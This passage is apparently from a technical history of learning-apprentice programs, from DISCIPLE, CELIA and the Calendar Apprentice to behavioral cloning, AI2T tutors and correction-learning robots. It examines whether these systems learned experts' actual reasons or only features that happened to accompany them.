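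The program therefore looks in the network for relations among the three objects in the solution and asks the expert whether each one justifies the action. The expert accepts two, that mowicoll glues the ring and that mowicoll glues the chassis assembly. The expert rejects a third, which is true but irrelevant to the joining, as the fact that both parts belong to a loudspeaker would be.

DISCIPLE proposes relations that are already in its knowledge base and accepted as true, so the expert only has to say which of them matter. ODYSSEUS, in a similar position, had to conjecture a new medical fact and then find out whether it was true. DISCIPLE's search is also small, because it covers only relations that link objects in the step.

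The accepted relations then serve as conditions for reusing the solution. Kodratoff and Tecuci (1989), in *The central role of explanations in disciple*, call them "(almost) sufficient conditions". They are not fully sufficient because an adhesive can stick to both parts and still be the wrong one to use.

### A condition with two bounds

The expert has solved one problem with one glue, and the program has to work out how generally the solution applies. It writes the rule with variables: to attach x to y, apply z to x and press x onto y. It then gives the rule two conditions at once.

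| | x and y | z | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | The ring and the chassis assembly | Mowicoll | z glues x, and z glues y |
| Upper bound | Any two objects | Any object | z glues x, and z glues y |

The lower bound covers only the case the expert solved. The upper bound drops every detail except the accepted relations and is assumed to be too broad. The correct condition should lie between them. The rules that remain possible at a given stage form what researchers call a version space, and DISCIPLE asks questions to shrink it.

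The upper bound is also DISCIPLE's definition of an analogy. Two problems are analogous if the accepted relations hold in both, however little their objects resemble each other. Winston's ANALOGY had carried explanations over from one object to another in a similar way, but without checking whether they still held. A determination, such as the statement that nationality determines language, justifies an analogy better, but somebody has to write it in advance. DISCIPLE based its analogies on the expert's answers and then checked them with the expert.

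DISCIPLE looks for objects that satisfy the upper bound but not the lower one, and proposes the corresponding solution. One proposal uses neoprene as the glue. The expert accepts it, so the program widens the lower bound just enough to include neoprene as well as mowicoll.

Another proposal uses scotch tape. Tape sticks to both parts, so it satisfies every condition the expert has approved, but the expert rejects the solution. The program finds a possible explanation, which is that mowicoll is fluid and scotch tape is not. Once the expert agrees, the program adds the condition that z must be fluid to the rule. Neoprene also meets this condition, since the neoprene here is a liquid adhesive.

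Mowicoll was fluid from the start, but nobody had mentioned it. An expert who had to explain the original solution would probably have said only that mowicoll sticks to both parts, because anyone who has used glue takes the rest for granted. The bad proposal revealed that the glue also had to be fluid.

This is why Kodratoff and Tecuci defend over-generalization, which most learning researchers tried to avoid. They call it harmless, and even "useful and necessary", when a program works with a user. If the program had generalized cautiously from mowicoll to liquid glues, it would have had the right rule by luck, with no evidence that liquidity mattered. But over-generalization is harmless only if the user checks every proposal before anyone acts on it.

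### When the program ran out of reasons

DISCIPLE could only propose relations that its knowledge base contained. If the base had not recorded whether an adhesive was fluid, the program could not have found the difference between mowicoll and tape, and the expert would have had to supply it. The expert would also have had to supply the explanation at the first step if no relation linked the ring, the assembly and the glue, or if the expert rejected every relation the program proposed.

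Tecuci and his later coauthors thought it sensible for the expert to supply a new term when the program's vocabulary was too poor to express a rule. A program has great trouble inventing such a term, but a person can often do it at once. If the expert cannot name the difference either, the program can rule out tape but not the other materials that share its fault, and the condition stays uncertain.

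The mid-1990s version of the system, DISCIPLE-OPS, shows that uncertainty in more detail. In *Building an Adaptive Agent to Monitor and Repair the Electrical Power System*, Tecuci, Hieb and Dybala describe how it learned to repair a simulated satellite with two solar panels, a battery, six switches that could stick and four ammeters to measure current.

In their example, ammeter 1 reads low during the day while switch 1 is open, and the human operator responds by cycling the switch, that is, by resetting it. The program asks which observations led to the repair, and the operator lists the low reading, the time of day and the open switch. Only then does it propose relations:

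- The open switch connects to the ammeter that reads low. The operator accepts this.
- The ammeter connects to a particular junction in the network. The operator rejects this.
- A solar panel connects to the open switch. The operator accepts this.

The first upper bound was very loose because it kept the connections but replaced everything else with variables, including the reading, the time and the position of the switch. Under that condition, the program could have proposed cycling a closed switch at midnight when every instrument reading was normal. A second fault, on the other panel, involved a low reading in daylight and an open switch, which matched the upper bound. The operator approved the proposed repair, and the program widened the lower bound from the first set of components to any ammeter, solar-panel switch and solar panel with the same connections.

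Later in training, the upper bound also required a low reading, daylight and an open switch. The two bounds still differed on whether the rule applied to power sources other than solar panels, and on the kind of switch.

DISCIPLE-OPS could use such a half-learned rule. If a fault matched the lower bound, the program issued the repair as routine. If it matched only the upper bound, the program proposed the repair and waited for the operator's approval. If no rule matched, the operator had to find a repair, and the program learned a new rule from it.

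Tecuci and colleagues say the bounds may never meet, but they do not count this as a weakness because the rules are useful in the meantime. The lower bound is a bigger worry. They treat a match with it as proof that the repair is correct, because the lower bound is supposed to be narrower than the true condition. But they concede that, with an incomplete vocabulary, it may cover cases in which the action is wrong. Those errors would occur among the routine repairs, which do not wait for approval. An operator who is watching can still correct them, but the plan was for the program eventually to run on its own.

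### What the expert's yes was evidence of

DISCIPLE learns from the reasons the expert accepts. Since every reason it learns from has been accepted, acceptance is useless here as evidence of intent, as the loudspeaker example shows.

The expert agreed that mowicoll glues both parts. That explains why the solution works, but not why the expert chose glue when screws, clips or a weld might also have held the ring. Perhaps the ring was too thin to drill, or the factory already had a mowicoll dispenser at that station. DISCIPLE could not have found such a reason by asking its questions, because it looked only for relations among the objects in the chosen solution, and screws were not among them. The rule it learned adds one more legal way to attach two parts, just as LEAP's rules gave legal ways to refine a circuit.

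The same is true of neoprene. By accepting it, the expert confirmed only that it would hold, not that anyone would choose it over mowicoll. The rule will not contain a preference, however many such proposals the expert approves.

Rejections are better evidence, since an expert has little reason to turn down a solution that works. They can still lead the program to a substitute reason at first. Suppose the expert turned down scotch tape because it peels off when the loudspeaker gets warm. The expert might still agree that tape is not fluid, and the rule would record fluidity as the reason. The program could then propose a liquid glue that softens with heat, the expert would reject that too, and the search for an explanation would start again. So the method tends to correct mistakes about what works, as long as the knowledge base contains the cases that expose them and the expert is patient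 enough to judge those cases. It has no similar way to correct a mistake about why the expert preferred glue, because every proposal from this rule uses the same method of joining.

DISCIPLE-OPS got somewhat closer to the operator's intent because it first asked which observations had led to the repair. The operator answered before seeing any of the program's reasons, which Protos's teacher usually could not do in the later sessions. But the program started its search from that answer, so the answer could not also serve as an independent check on what the search found. For that, the program would have had to record its own candidate reasons before asking.

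DISCIPLE could also have asked the expert to solve each made-up problem before it showed its own solution. If the expert also chose a liquid glue, the rule would have predicted the expert's choice. If the expert chose screws, the program would have learned that something about these parts favors screws, which yes and no answers could not have revealed. Solving the problems would have taken the expert more time than answering yes or no.

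The published evidence for DISCIPLE consists of worked examples. Tecuci and colleagues list applications to loudspeakers, inorganic chemistry, robot planning and questions about geography, and describe their satellite work as initial results. The examples make the mechanism clear but cannot show how often an expert accepts an irrelevant relation because it sounds right, or how many proposals an expert must judge before a rule is reliable.

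### Predicting the expert before explaining

Michael Redmond, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, modeled CELIA on trade-school students learning to repair cars. The program followed an instructor's diagnosis of a fault. At each step it predicted what the instructor would do next, compared the prediction with what happened, and tried to explain any difference.

*Combining Explanation Types for Learning by Understanding Instructional Examples* (Redmond, 1989) treats a correct prediction as a successful explanation. CELIA stored past diagnoses in pieces, one for each goal, such as forming a hypothesis, testing it or repairing a fault. To predict the next step, it retrieved the piece that served the current goal in the most similar situation. Like DISCIPLE, CELIA reasoned by analogy, but it compared whole situations feature by feature, whereas DISCIPLE required a few approved relations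 to hold.

When a prediction failed, CELIA first checked whether the instructor was pursuing a different goal. In one run, Redmond removed the program's knowledge that a mechanic tests a hypothesis before acting on it. A car was stalling, and the instructor had just suggested that the idle speed was too low. CELIA predicted that the instructor would turn the screw that raises the idle speed. Instead, the instructor drove the car until it stalled and read the temperature gauge, which showed that the engine was cold.

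These actions did not fit any diagnostic goal that CELIA knew, but they fit a general goal of testing a decision. CELIA created a version of that goal for diagnosis and stored the episode under it. Real novices need to learn this too. One student in the studies that inspired CELIA had a reasonable hypothesis but started the repair without testing it.

ODYSSEUS could not have learned this, because it treated its knowledge of strategy as complete and every failure as a gap in its medical knowledge. CELIA could learn a missing purpose if it could derive that purpose from a more general one it already had.

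Often the goal was right and only the choice within it was wrong. A stalling engine may have a low idle speed or a faulty choke thermostat, and a causal theory can explain the stall either way. CELIA predicted the thermostat, and the instructor chose the idle speed. Since no proof could favor one over the other, CELIA changed the way it searched its memory. It found an earlier case in which the hypothesis had been low idle speed and compared both cases with the present car:

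- Features that matched the idle-speed case better became more important. These were the faults already confirmed or ruled out, the tests done and the repairs tried.
- Features that matched the thermostat case better became less important. They included the type of car, its owner and how often the trouble occurred.

Much of this is sensible, since who owns a car has little to do with its choke. But one comparison also led the program to give less weight to how often the fault occurred, which might matter a lot for some other fault. Redmond calls the adjustment an implicit way of explaining the instructor's choice. He argues that a mechanic's preference among hypotheses comes from experience and instruction, not from statistics or proof. If he is right, a set of weights may be a fair model of how the mechanic decides, and there may be no better reason for the program to find, though it still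 cannot distinguish a considered choice from a habit.

CELIA could also fill some causal gaps. For example, an instructor may suspect a cracked distributor cap because the engine turns over but will not start. The crack lets in moisture, which weakens the current to the spark plugs, so they fail to ignite the fuel. A student who does not know that moisture weakens the current can infer it from general knowledge of how water affects electricity and from trust in the instructor. ODYSSEUS checked such conjectures against a library of cases, whereas CELIA relied heavily on the instructor's authority to justify them.

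### How well the predictions did

Redmond tested how accurately CELIA predicted the expert's actions, the third of the three tests of intent. *Educational Implications of CELIA* (Redmond, 1994) reports a trial with 24 examples of expert diagnosis, which covered eight faults, mostly in the fuel system. He presented the examples in ten random orders. Accuracy improved sharply after a few examples.

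CELIA's improvement is weaker evidence that it learned the expert's reasons than it first appears. In a separate study, *Evaluating CELIA*, Redmond (1994) switched off every kind of learning except the storing of new cases. CELIA's predictions of the expert's actions still improved dramatically, without new causal links or adjusted weights. The 24 examples covered eight faults, an average of three each, so a learner could often do well by repeating what the instructor had done the last time. Any claim that explanation helped should be tested against a learner that only copies the nearest case.

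CELIA also received the instructor's actions in a coded form that labeled each one as a test, a question, a hypothesis or an ordinary action. In one example, the instructor announces a test of whether the fast idle speed is low, then removes the air cleaner and connects a tachometer. A student in a garage might see only the instructor taking off the air cleaner. Redmond acknowledges that this input made the details of each goal easy to get, and left inferring goals from rougher input to later work.

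Prediction had one advantage over DISCIPLE's questions. CELIA predicted the instructor's step before seeing it, so the step could prove the prediction wrong without anyone having to judge a proposed reason. CELIA's accuracy did not rise steadily, because some problems were harder than others, memory sometimes held no suitable case, and a larger memory sometimes gave CELIA more chances to retrieve the wrong one.

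## Inducing rules from repeated cases: 1989 to the mid-1990s

DISCIPLE and CELIA tried to learn something from each step an expert took. Other programs used induction, which puts off learning until there are many similar steps to compare. Induction can work without a theory of why the expert acted, if the program sees enough cases and each case's description includes whatever the expert was responding to.

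Around 1989, researchers began using induction to fill gaps in explanations of experts' actions. Within a few years, others were using induction without any explanation.

### Explaining part of a concept and inducing the rest

Many concepts have one part that a theory can explain and another that it cannot. Mooney (1993), in *Induction Over the Unexplained*, gives the example of a birthday party, where some actions serve a goal and others are ritual. His IOU method, which dates from 1989, takes the explainable part from a domain theory and finds the rest by comparing examples.

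Mooney got the idea partly from an experiment by Ahn and Brewer on how people learn about unfamiliar ceremonies. One was the potlatch, held by Native American peoples of the Northwest. Much of it makes sense as a plan to raise the host's social status. People learned the parts that served this plan from a single account, but needed several accounts to learn the ritual parts.

In Mooney's worked example, the domain theory is the familiar one about cups, with two changes. It has an extra rule that a narrow, insulating object can be gripped without a handle. Its conclusion is also "drinking vessel" instead of "cup", because nothing in the theory separates cups from mugs or glasses. IOU receives five objects, all of them light cylinders with a flat bottom and an upward concavity:

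| Object | Cup? | Handle | Width | Insulating | Color | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup 1 | Yes | Yes | Small | No | White | Small |
| Cup 2 | Yes | No | Small | Yes | Red | Small |
| Shot glass | No | No | Small | Yes | White | Tiny |
| Mug | No | Yes | Medium | No | Copper | Large |
| Can | No | No | Small | No | Silver | Small |

It then works in five steps:

1. It lists every feature that the theory could use in a proof. That covers eight of the eleven features and leaves color, volume and shape.
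2. It discards the can, which the theory already excludes because nobody could grip it with a hot drink inside.
3. It deletes the eight explainable features from the other four objects.
4. It passes what remains to ID3, a standard induction program and the forerunner of C4.5. ID3 finds that a small volume separates the cups from the rest.
5. It joins the two parts, so that a cup is a drinking vessel with a small volume.

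When ID3 gets all five objects and all eleven features, it does much worse. The can has the same volume as the cups, so color becomes the most informative feature, and ID3 produces the rule that a cup is either red, or white with a handle.

IOU also needs fewer examples because it searches fewer features. For concepts that are lists of required features, Mooney shows that the minimum number of examples shrinks in proportion to u/n, where n is the number of features and u is the number that the theory leaves unexplained. If each requirement can be a choice among up to k features, the ratio becomes (u/n)^k. When k is 5, a theory that explains only a tenth of the features cuts the examples needed to about 59% of the original number.

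Mooney tested IOU on artificial objects, defining a cup as a small drinking vessel in any of three shapes. After 30 examples, IOU was only about five percentage points more accurate than ID3, but the rules they learned differed more than that figure suggests. In a run that Mooney picked at random, IOU found the exact definition. ID3's rule was 92% accurate but ignored whether an object had a bottom, was light or could be gripped. One of its clauses would accept any small cylinder, including a length of pipe.

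Mooney also used the 226 hearing cases from the work on Protos. He made a flawed theory by running ID3 on all the cases and then removing a fifth of the features from each disorder's rules. The resulting theory was right 39% of the time. After 50 examples, IOU matched what induction alone achieved with about 150. However, the theory contained information about the test cases, much as SKIPPER's artificial expert did. When he built it from separate cases, IOU's lead over ID3 was no longer significant by the time both had been trained on 110 examples.

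IOU is useful for learning from an expert because it keeps the two parts of a concept separate, so readers can see which conditions rest on the theory and which rest only on the examples. But the unexplained part mixes conventions with conditions whose reasons are missing from the theory. A cup's small volume is partly practical, since people want more coffee than a shot glass holds. IOU cannot recognize this, so it treats volume as it would a pure convention, such as the color of birthday candles.

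IOU also assumes that the theory and the induced part never need the same feature. If a cup had to have a handle, IOU could not learn this, because the theory already uses handles and IOU deletes them from the examples. In *Automated Knowledge-Base Refinement*, Mooney concedes that IOU could repair only one type of over-general theory. His later program EITHER could also add and delete whole rules. With 100 examples, it raised the accuracy of two sets of rules from real experts, one for soybean diseases and one for recognizing a type of DNA sequence, by 30 percentage points each.

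### Using a failed explanation to direct induction

IOU needs a theory that can explain every example at least as a member of some broader concept. Danyluk's *Finding New Rules for Incomplete Theories* (1989) addressed explanations that cannot be completed because a rule is missing. Her program, Gemini, used the incomplete explanation to decide which features to examine.

Suppose the cup theory has no rule for what makes an object liftable. Gemini can prove that a particular cup is an open vessel because it is concave, and that it is stable because it has a flat bottom. The proof stops at "liftable", so Gemini needs a rule for that property. It gives concavity and the flat bottom lower priority because the explanation already uses them. It then compares the cup with similar examples from its memory. If they are all light and have handles, it can add the rule that a light object with a handle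 is liftable.

Gemini formed rules from several examples, which it grouped itself without a teacher to select them, whereas Hall's programs could turn a single precedent into a rule.

Danyluk sets aside the used features because the separate parts of an explanation rarely depend on the same details. This is usually true of cups, but not of DeJong and Mooney's cup with the suitcase handle arching over the top. If the missing rule were about what makes a cup easy to drink from, both the handle and the concavity would matter, but Gemini would rank both low because it had used them to explain lifting and holding liquid. Since it only lowers their priority, it could still use them given enough examples.

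The remaining features can also mislead the program. Gemini's partial explanation would not remove "ceramic" from the two cups in Danyluk's survey. No proof uses the material, so it keeps its full priority.

Unlike DISCIPLE, Gemini added rules without asking the user to approve them, so Danyluk preferred rules that were too narrow to rules that were too broad. She had run early tests on diagnosing faults in computer networks, and for the main experiment she planned to delete rules at random from complete theories and see whether Gemini could recreate them. This is a good design for studying reasons as well as accuracy, because comparing each new rule with the deleted one would show whether it gave the right answers for a different reason.

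### The Calendar Apprentice

Tom Mitchell, one of LEAP's designers, later worked with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University on an apprentice for scheduling a professor's meetings, a job with almost no theory behind it. The Calendar Apprentice, or CAP, used the choices it observed as data to predict the next one, without trying to explain them.

CAP became the first learning apprentice in routine use in June 1991, when a secretary began using it to manage a faculty member's calendar. When the secretary added a meeting, CAP asked for details such as the event type and attendees. It suggested values for the length, place, day and time, which the secretary could keep or change, and the final choices became training examples. CAP also looked up the attendees' positions and departments, so that a rule could cover all graduate students instead of one student by name.

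Each night CAP learned new rules from recent meetings. It built a decision tree for each of the four choices, turned every path through a tree into a rule, and dropped conditions that did not improve accuracy. It then ranked the new rules alongside older ones by how well they performed. A typical rule might set a meeting's length at an hour when the only attendee was one of the professor's students.

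In an early trial on two features of meetings, the learned rules did about as well as hand-written rules. By 1994, CAP had been running for about five user-years and had learned several thousand rules. Averaged over the four choices, its suggestions were right roughly half the time. This was respectable, since the secretary could correct a mistake with a few keystrokes. The suggestions could not all have been right, because a meeting's time depends partly on when the other people are free.

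CAP's accuracy fell when a new semester began, because courses, rooms and regular meetings changed. It recovered as new meetings replaced old ones in the training data. Training on a shorter period would have let CAP adapt sooner but left it fewer meetings to learn from.

The accuracy figure may also include suggestions that users accepted without preferring them. A secretary with no strong view about the length of a meeting might leave the suggested hour in place, and CAP would then record a correct prediction and gain another example in favor of the rule.

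### A feature that goes with the reason

The drop in accuracy at each new semester suggests that some of CAP's rules relied on features that happened to coincide with the real reason for a choice. Suppose a professor gives an hour to students who are writing a thesis proposal and half an hour to everyone else. In the spring, the three students writing proposals are also the only three in the robotics group. The program's data include each student's group but not whether the student is writing a proposal, so the program learns that robotics students get an hour. This rule is right for every meeting that spring.

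In the fall, the three have finished their proposals and get half an hour, while two students in the vision group start writing theirs and get an hour, so the rule is now wrong about all five. One spring meeting with a robotics student who was not writing a proposal could have exposed the problem earlier, but there were none.

After a few weeks, the program learns that vision students get an hour, and its accuracy recovers. But it has only replaced one feature that accompanies the professor's reason with another, so it is no closer to learning the reason itself. More meetings recorded with the same features would not help much. Someone has to notice the pattern and add the missing fact to the records.

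Edward Wisniewski's 1989 experiment, which Mooney used to test IOU as a model of human learning, shows how this happens with people. Participants learned to distinguish two invented product categories, Morneks and Plapels, from 15 examples of each. Half knew that Morneks were for killing bugs and Plapels for wallpapering. The others learned from the same examples without knowing the purposes.

In the examples, the accompanying features predicted the category at least as well as the relevant ones. "Manufactured in Florida" appeared only among the Morneks, so it predicted the category perfectly. "Contains poison", which matters for killing bugs, appeared equally often in both categories. A program that looked only for differences between the categories would keep "manufactured in Florida" and discard "contains poison".

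Participants then rated new products from 1 to 7, where 7 meant the most confidence in the intended category:

| Features of the new product | Knew the purposes | Did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Both relevant and accompanying features of one category | 6.43 | 6.54 |
| Only the relevant features | 6.16 | 5.93 |
| Only the accompanying features | 6.04 | 6.36 |
| Accompanying features of one category, relevant features of the other | 4.00 | 5.02 |

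The two groups nearly agreed on ordinary products. They differed most on the mixed ones, such as a product that was made in Florida, was stored in a garage, contained a sticky substance and was sprayed on walls. For these, the rating measures confidence in the category that the accompanying features suggest. Participants who did not know the purposes leaned toward calling the wall product a Mornek, and those who knew were undecided. So knowing the purpose weakened the influence of the accompanying features without removing it.

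Mooney reproduced this pattern by giving explained features twice the weight of unexplained ones. A purely inductive program gave results similar to those of the participants who did not know the products' purposes. But Wisniewski told the other participants what the products were for, and an apprentice that only watches an expert has to work that out.

### Cloning skilled pilots

Other researchers applied induction to physical skills, where an expert may act too quickly to give a reason. In behavioral cloning, they record a skilled operator's actions, run an induction program on the record, and use the resulting rules to control the same machine. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a 1992 experiment in which Sammut and three colleagues built autopilots this way.

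Three people each flew the same plan 30 times in a flight simulator. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, leveled out, turned right, turned left back toward the runway, lined up and landed. Whenever a pilot changed a control, the computer recorded the action and the state of the aircraft. The flights produced about 90,000 records.

The records did not include what had prompted each action, and Bain and Sammut write that "there is no way of knowing" what the stimulus was. A pilot needs at least a second to respond to something sudden, and often prepares a response before the event. The researchers estimated the stimulus by pairing each action with the state of the aircraft a short time earlier.

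The researchers cloned each pilot separately because the pilots had different habits. To hold a steady altitude, for example, a pilot can adjust either the throttle or the elevators, which tilt the nose up and down. The researchers divided the flight into seven stages and had C4.5 build four decision trees for each stage, one for each control. Handwritten code decided when each stage ended, so the clones did not have to work out the order of the maneuvers.

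Some of the rules were very simple. One pilot's take-off rule was to pull back firmly on the stick if the plane was moving and its nose was no more than 4 degrees above the horizon, and otherwise to hold the stick level. Because of the built-in delay, the nose rose to about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot did. In the left turn, one tree banked the plane and another pulled back on the stick whenever the plane was banked. Together they produced a coordinated turn, although the trees were not connected and neither represented the purpose of pulling back, which is to keep the nose from dropping.

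The clones could fly more smoothly than their pilots. C4.5 removes branches that are based on few examples, which gets rid of many slips and the corrections that follow them. But it cannot distinguish a slip from a deliberate action that was rarely needed, so it may also discard what the pilot knew about unusual situations.

Most of the clones' weaknesses came from having no goals. Each rule linked a situation directly to an action, and a clone could fail completely in situations outside the recorded flights. When a gust pushes the plane's nose down, a pilot knows what attitude to restore and can choose any control that restores it, whereas a clone can only repeat what its pilot did in the nearest recorded situation. Adding disturbances to the training flights helped somewhat by widening the range of situations, but the clones still had no representation of what their actions were for.

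The rules could also depend on features that accompanied an action but were not the reason for it. When C4.5 built the tree for the flaps, it could use the settings of the other controls as features. If a pilot always reduced the throttle just before lowering the flaps on approach, the tree might learn to lower the flaps when the throttle was low. The rule would match every recorded approach, but it could lower the flaps at the wrong moment when the throttle was low for some other reason.

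Such faults were hard to find by reading the rules. The trees were often so large that Bain and Sammut had to oversimplify the ones for the turn to make them readable. For the approach and landing, the earlier method produced 8,542 lines of code.

### Separating goals from the means of reaching them

One remedy was to get the goals from the expert. In Stirling's CHURPS (1995), an expert rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each control affected each quantity the operator wanted to manage. From these ratings, the program worked out which control to use for each deviation and what to do if a control failed. It also needed much more exact goals than the cloning experiment, in which pilots were told to turn left until they faced the runway. CHURPS needed target values for the bank, pitch, airspeed and rate of climb throughout the turn. Bain and Sammut found its controllers smoother and more robust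 than the clones, though the method required more work from the expert.

Their own program, GRAIL, tried to learn the goals from the recorded flights. It induced two sets of rules:

- **Effects rules** link a control setting to what the aircraft does. One of them is that an elevator setting of −0.28 raises the nose at a speed of 3 units.
- **Goals rules** link the aircraft's position to the state the pilot seemed to be aiming for. One of them is that the nose should be 10 degrees up during most of the climb.

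Suppose the plane is at 500 feet and its nose is 9.7 degrees up. The goals rule sets a target of 10 degrees, so the nose has to rise by 0.3 degrees. GRAIL finds the effects rule that comes closest to producing this change and sets the elevators to −0.28. If a gust then pushes the nose to 10.1 degrees, GRAIL selects a setting that lowers it in the same way. The training flights need not include such a gust, because GRAIL works out the action from the goal each time.

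GRAIL's rules took 65 lines of code for take-off, compared with 221 for the earlier method, and 680 for the approach and landing, compared with 8,542. GRAIL also learned from fewer flights, one instead of 30 for take-off and five instead of 30 for landing, though it sampled each flight about five times a second instead of only when a control changed. The landing figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier clones could land, whereas GRAIL could make a reasonable approach to the runway but had not yet landed. Bain and Sammut expected GRAIL to be more robust but acknowledged that they had not shown this.

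Separating effects rules from goals rules also lets researchers check each set differently. They can test effects rules in the simulator without knowing anything about the pilot, because these rules are claims about the aircraft. Goals rules are claims about the pilot, and the recorded flights support them only for the situations those flights contain. GRAIL's goals for the take-off stage depended only on height and distance, and Bain and Sammut note that a pilot would use many other features.

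Those goals may have accompanied others. A nose angle of 10 degrees makes sense in a climb if it gives a good rate of ascent at a safe speed. At 500 feet with the engine working normally, that angle does give a safe speed, so a program that learns the angle reproduces the climb.

In 2003, Isaac and Sammut reported in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* that they could reuse learned maneuvers on a flight path that included new ones. They had also improved performance by allowing for the pilots' reaction times and their habit of anticipating goals, which the first clones had handled with a fixed delay. Flying a new path is a stronger test than repeating the old one, and the result supports their claim that the skill carries over. Showing whether a program has learned the pilot's goal would take a different test, such as cutting engine power during the climb. A pilot who cared about speed would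 lower the nose, while a clone that had learned only the angle would hold it at 10 degrees until the plane stalled.

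## The same failure in tutoring programs, robots and language models: 2005 to 2026

Later programs were also given human choices that they could not explain. Teachers build tutoring software by demonstrating solutions to a program, people correct robots by pushing on their arms, and developers train language models on questions with answers but no reasoning. The designers of these systems also needed a fallback, and several arrived at versions of the ones in LEAP, ODYSSEUS and Protos.

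### Explaining a number with a formula

A computer tutor that follows a student's work line by line needs rules for every correct next step. Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger (2024), in *AI2T*, cite an estimate that such tutors take 200 to 300 hours of programming for each hour of instruction. Their program, also called AI2T, learns the rules from a teacher who solves a few problems and then marks the program's attempts. Earlier programs in this line of work include SimStudent, which dates from about 2005, and the Apprentice Learner. *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2021) describes these two as models of how human students learn, and both can learn skills by working through tutors built for people.

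The teacher's step is usually a number entered in a box. To explain it, these programs search for a formula that produces the number from other numbers on the screen. They build the formula from a library of known operations, which is their domain theory.

Suppose the problem is 4/5 × 8/3 and the teacher enters 15 as the new denominator. The formula 5 × 3 gives 15, but so does 4 + 8 + 3. On the next problem, 1/2 × 3/5, the same two formulas give 10 and 9. A program that had learned the sum would enter 9, and the teacher would have to correct it.

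AI2T's search may return a few formulas or thousands. Weitekamp and colleagues let the teacher narrow them down by clicking on the numbers used to get the answer, which very often leaves only one formula. For example, clicking on the 5 and the 3 excludes the sum. The teacher can also describe the formula in words or symbols, or pick it from a list.

Protos also asked its teacher to explain, but AI2T's questions take less work to answer and give better evidence. A teacher can click on the inputs without looking at the program's formula, so the clicks can contradict it. Even the list lets the teacher choose among rival explanations, which Protos never offered.

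The search can find only formulas built from the operations in its library. Weitekamp and colleagues used a few arithmetic operations, which were enough for adding columns of numbers and calculating with fractions. Suppose a chemistry teacher enters 18, the mass in grams of a mole of water, after working it out from a periodic table that is not on the screen. A program that knows only arithmetic may find no formula, and then the number alone gives it no more to generalize than LEAP had in a circuit it could not verify. If the problem happens to contain a 3 and a 6, the program will find 3 × 6, a substitute reason that looks right until a later problem contains different numbers. The teacher could catch the error earlier, since none of the numbers on the screen would be the right one to click.

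A program that has learned a correct formula must also learn when to use it. When AI2T was learning from the problem 1/9 + 1/3, it proposed multiplying the two numerators, which is right for multiplying fractions but not for adding them. AI2T keeps a set of good conditions that fit the teacher's marks so far, much as DISCIPLE kept a range between two bounds. It calculates a certainty score for each proposed step from how far those conditions agree with each other. The wrong step for 1/9 + 1/3 scored 49% and the right one 66%. In simulations, the score tended to rise with accuracy, which helps a teacher decide when to stop training. But it can also mislead, as in another session when AI2T gave two wrong steps 97% each.

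In the studies that Weitekamp and colleagues review, untrained users of the earlier programs never produced a tutor that accepted every correct step and no wrong ones. Sometimes the programs' own builders failed too. The simulations of AI2T supplied the formula and its inputs with each demonstration, to imitate a teacher who always picks the right explanation. Nearly all the remaining errors were therefore about when to act, and the simulations did not test how often the program would find the teacher's formula on its own.

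School arithmetic also makes the teacher's reason unusually easy to recover. A teacher who writes 15 is following a standard procedure, so the formula is almost the same as the reason. When a circuit designer chooses among three correct circuits, a formula showing that the chosen circuit is correct does not explain the choice.

### How a robot can tell that it does not understand a push

Some household robots learn what people want from physical corrections. For example, when a person pushes a robot arm that is carrying a cup across a table, the robot changes its plan for the rest of the task. The robot represents a goal as weights on a list of features, such as how high the cup is above the table and how close it comes to a laptop. A push that lowers the cup raises the weight on keeping it near the table.

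Most methods of this kind treat every push as evidence about the weights. If the person was turning the cup upright and the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, the robot will still detect some change in height and learn from that. ODYSSEUS likewise treated its strategy knowledge as complete.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot estimate whether any goal it could represent would explain the person's action. They start from a standard model in which people tend to choose actions with a low cost, but not perfectly:

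P(action | θ, β) ∝ e^(−β × cost under θ)

Here θ is the set of weights, and β measures how closely the person's behavior follows them. The person acts at random when β = 0 and always takes the best action when β is very large. Researchers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimated it along with θ, arguing that if the person's real concern is missing from the list, an action will look nearly random under every θ. They also fixed the overall size of θ, because doubling all the weights and halving β would give the same probabilities.

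They first tried this on full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot had three features: the speed of the motion, the distance from the table and the distance from the laptop. After a simulated demonstration that kept the cup close to the table, most of the probability was on the right weights, with the highest available β. After one that kept the cup away from a person's body, for which the robot had no feature, the probability was spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

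This calculation is too slow for a robot that must respond to a push while it is moving, so Bobu and colleagues derived a shortcut:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

In this formula, u is the person's push, and u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. The arm has seven joints, so k is 7, and λ sets how much people are assumed to mind effort. A person who wants the cup lower and pushes straight down has used about the smallest push that would lower it that far. A person who pushes mostly sideways could have lowered the cup by the same amount with far less effort, so they were probably not trying to change its height. With λ set to 1, a push of squared size 10 gives a β of 3.5 if the smallest push has squared size 9, but only about 0.44 if the smallest push has squared size 2.

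The robot then adjusts its weights by an amount that depends on this estimate:

new θ = old θ − α × p × (features after the push − features before)

The step size is α, and p is the probability that the robot's features can explain the push. The robot learns as earlier methods did if p is 1 and learns nothing if p is 0. To relate p to β, the researchers told people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew which pushes the features could explain.

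LEAP refused outright, whereas the robot discounts a push by degrees. LEAP tested whether a step was correct, but the robot's test concerns the person's reason, and it discounts a push if none of the goals it can represent would have led a person to push that way. Bobu and colleagues also mention other uses for a low β. For example, a robot that works jointly with a person might stop and ask for clarification.

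They tested the method with 12 people, who corrected either the cup's height or its angle. The robot had a feature for the relevant quantity only some of the time. When the feature was missing, the robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behavior if it estimated β than if it kept β fixed. When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly, so caution did not seem to keep the robot from learning useful lessons. In the survey, the methods differed significantly on unintended learning, but not on whether the robot seemed to understand what the person wanted. That fits the design, since a robot that discounts a push avoids learning the wrong thing but still does not learn what the person meant.

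### When the wrong goal fits

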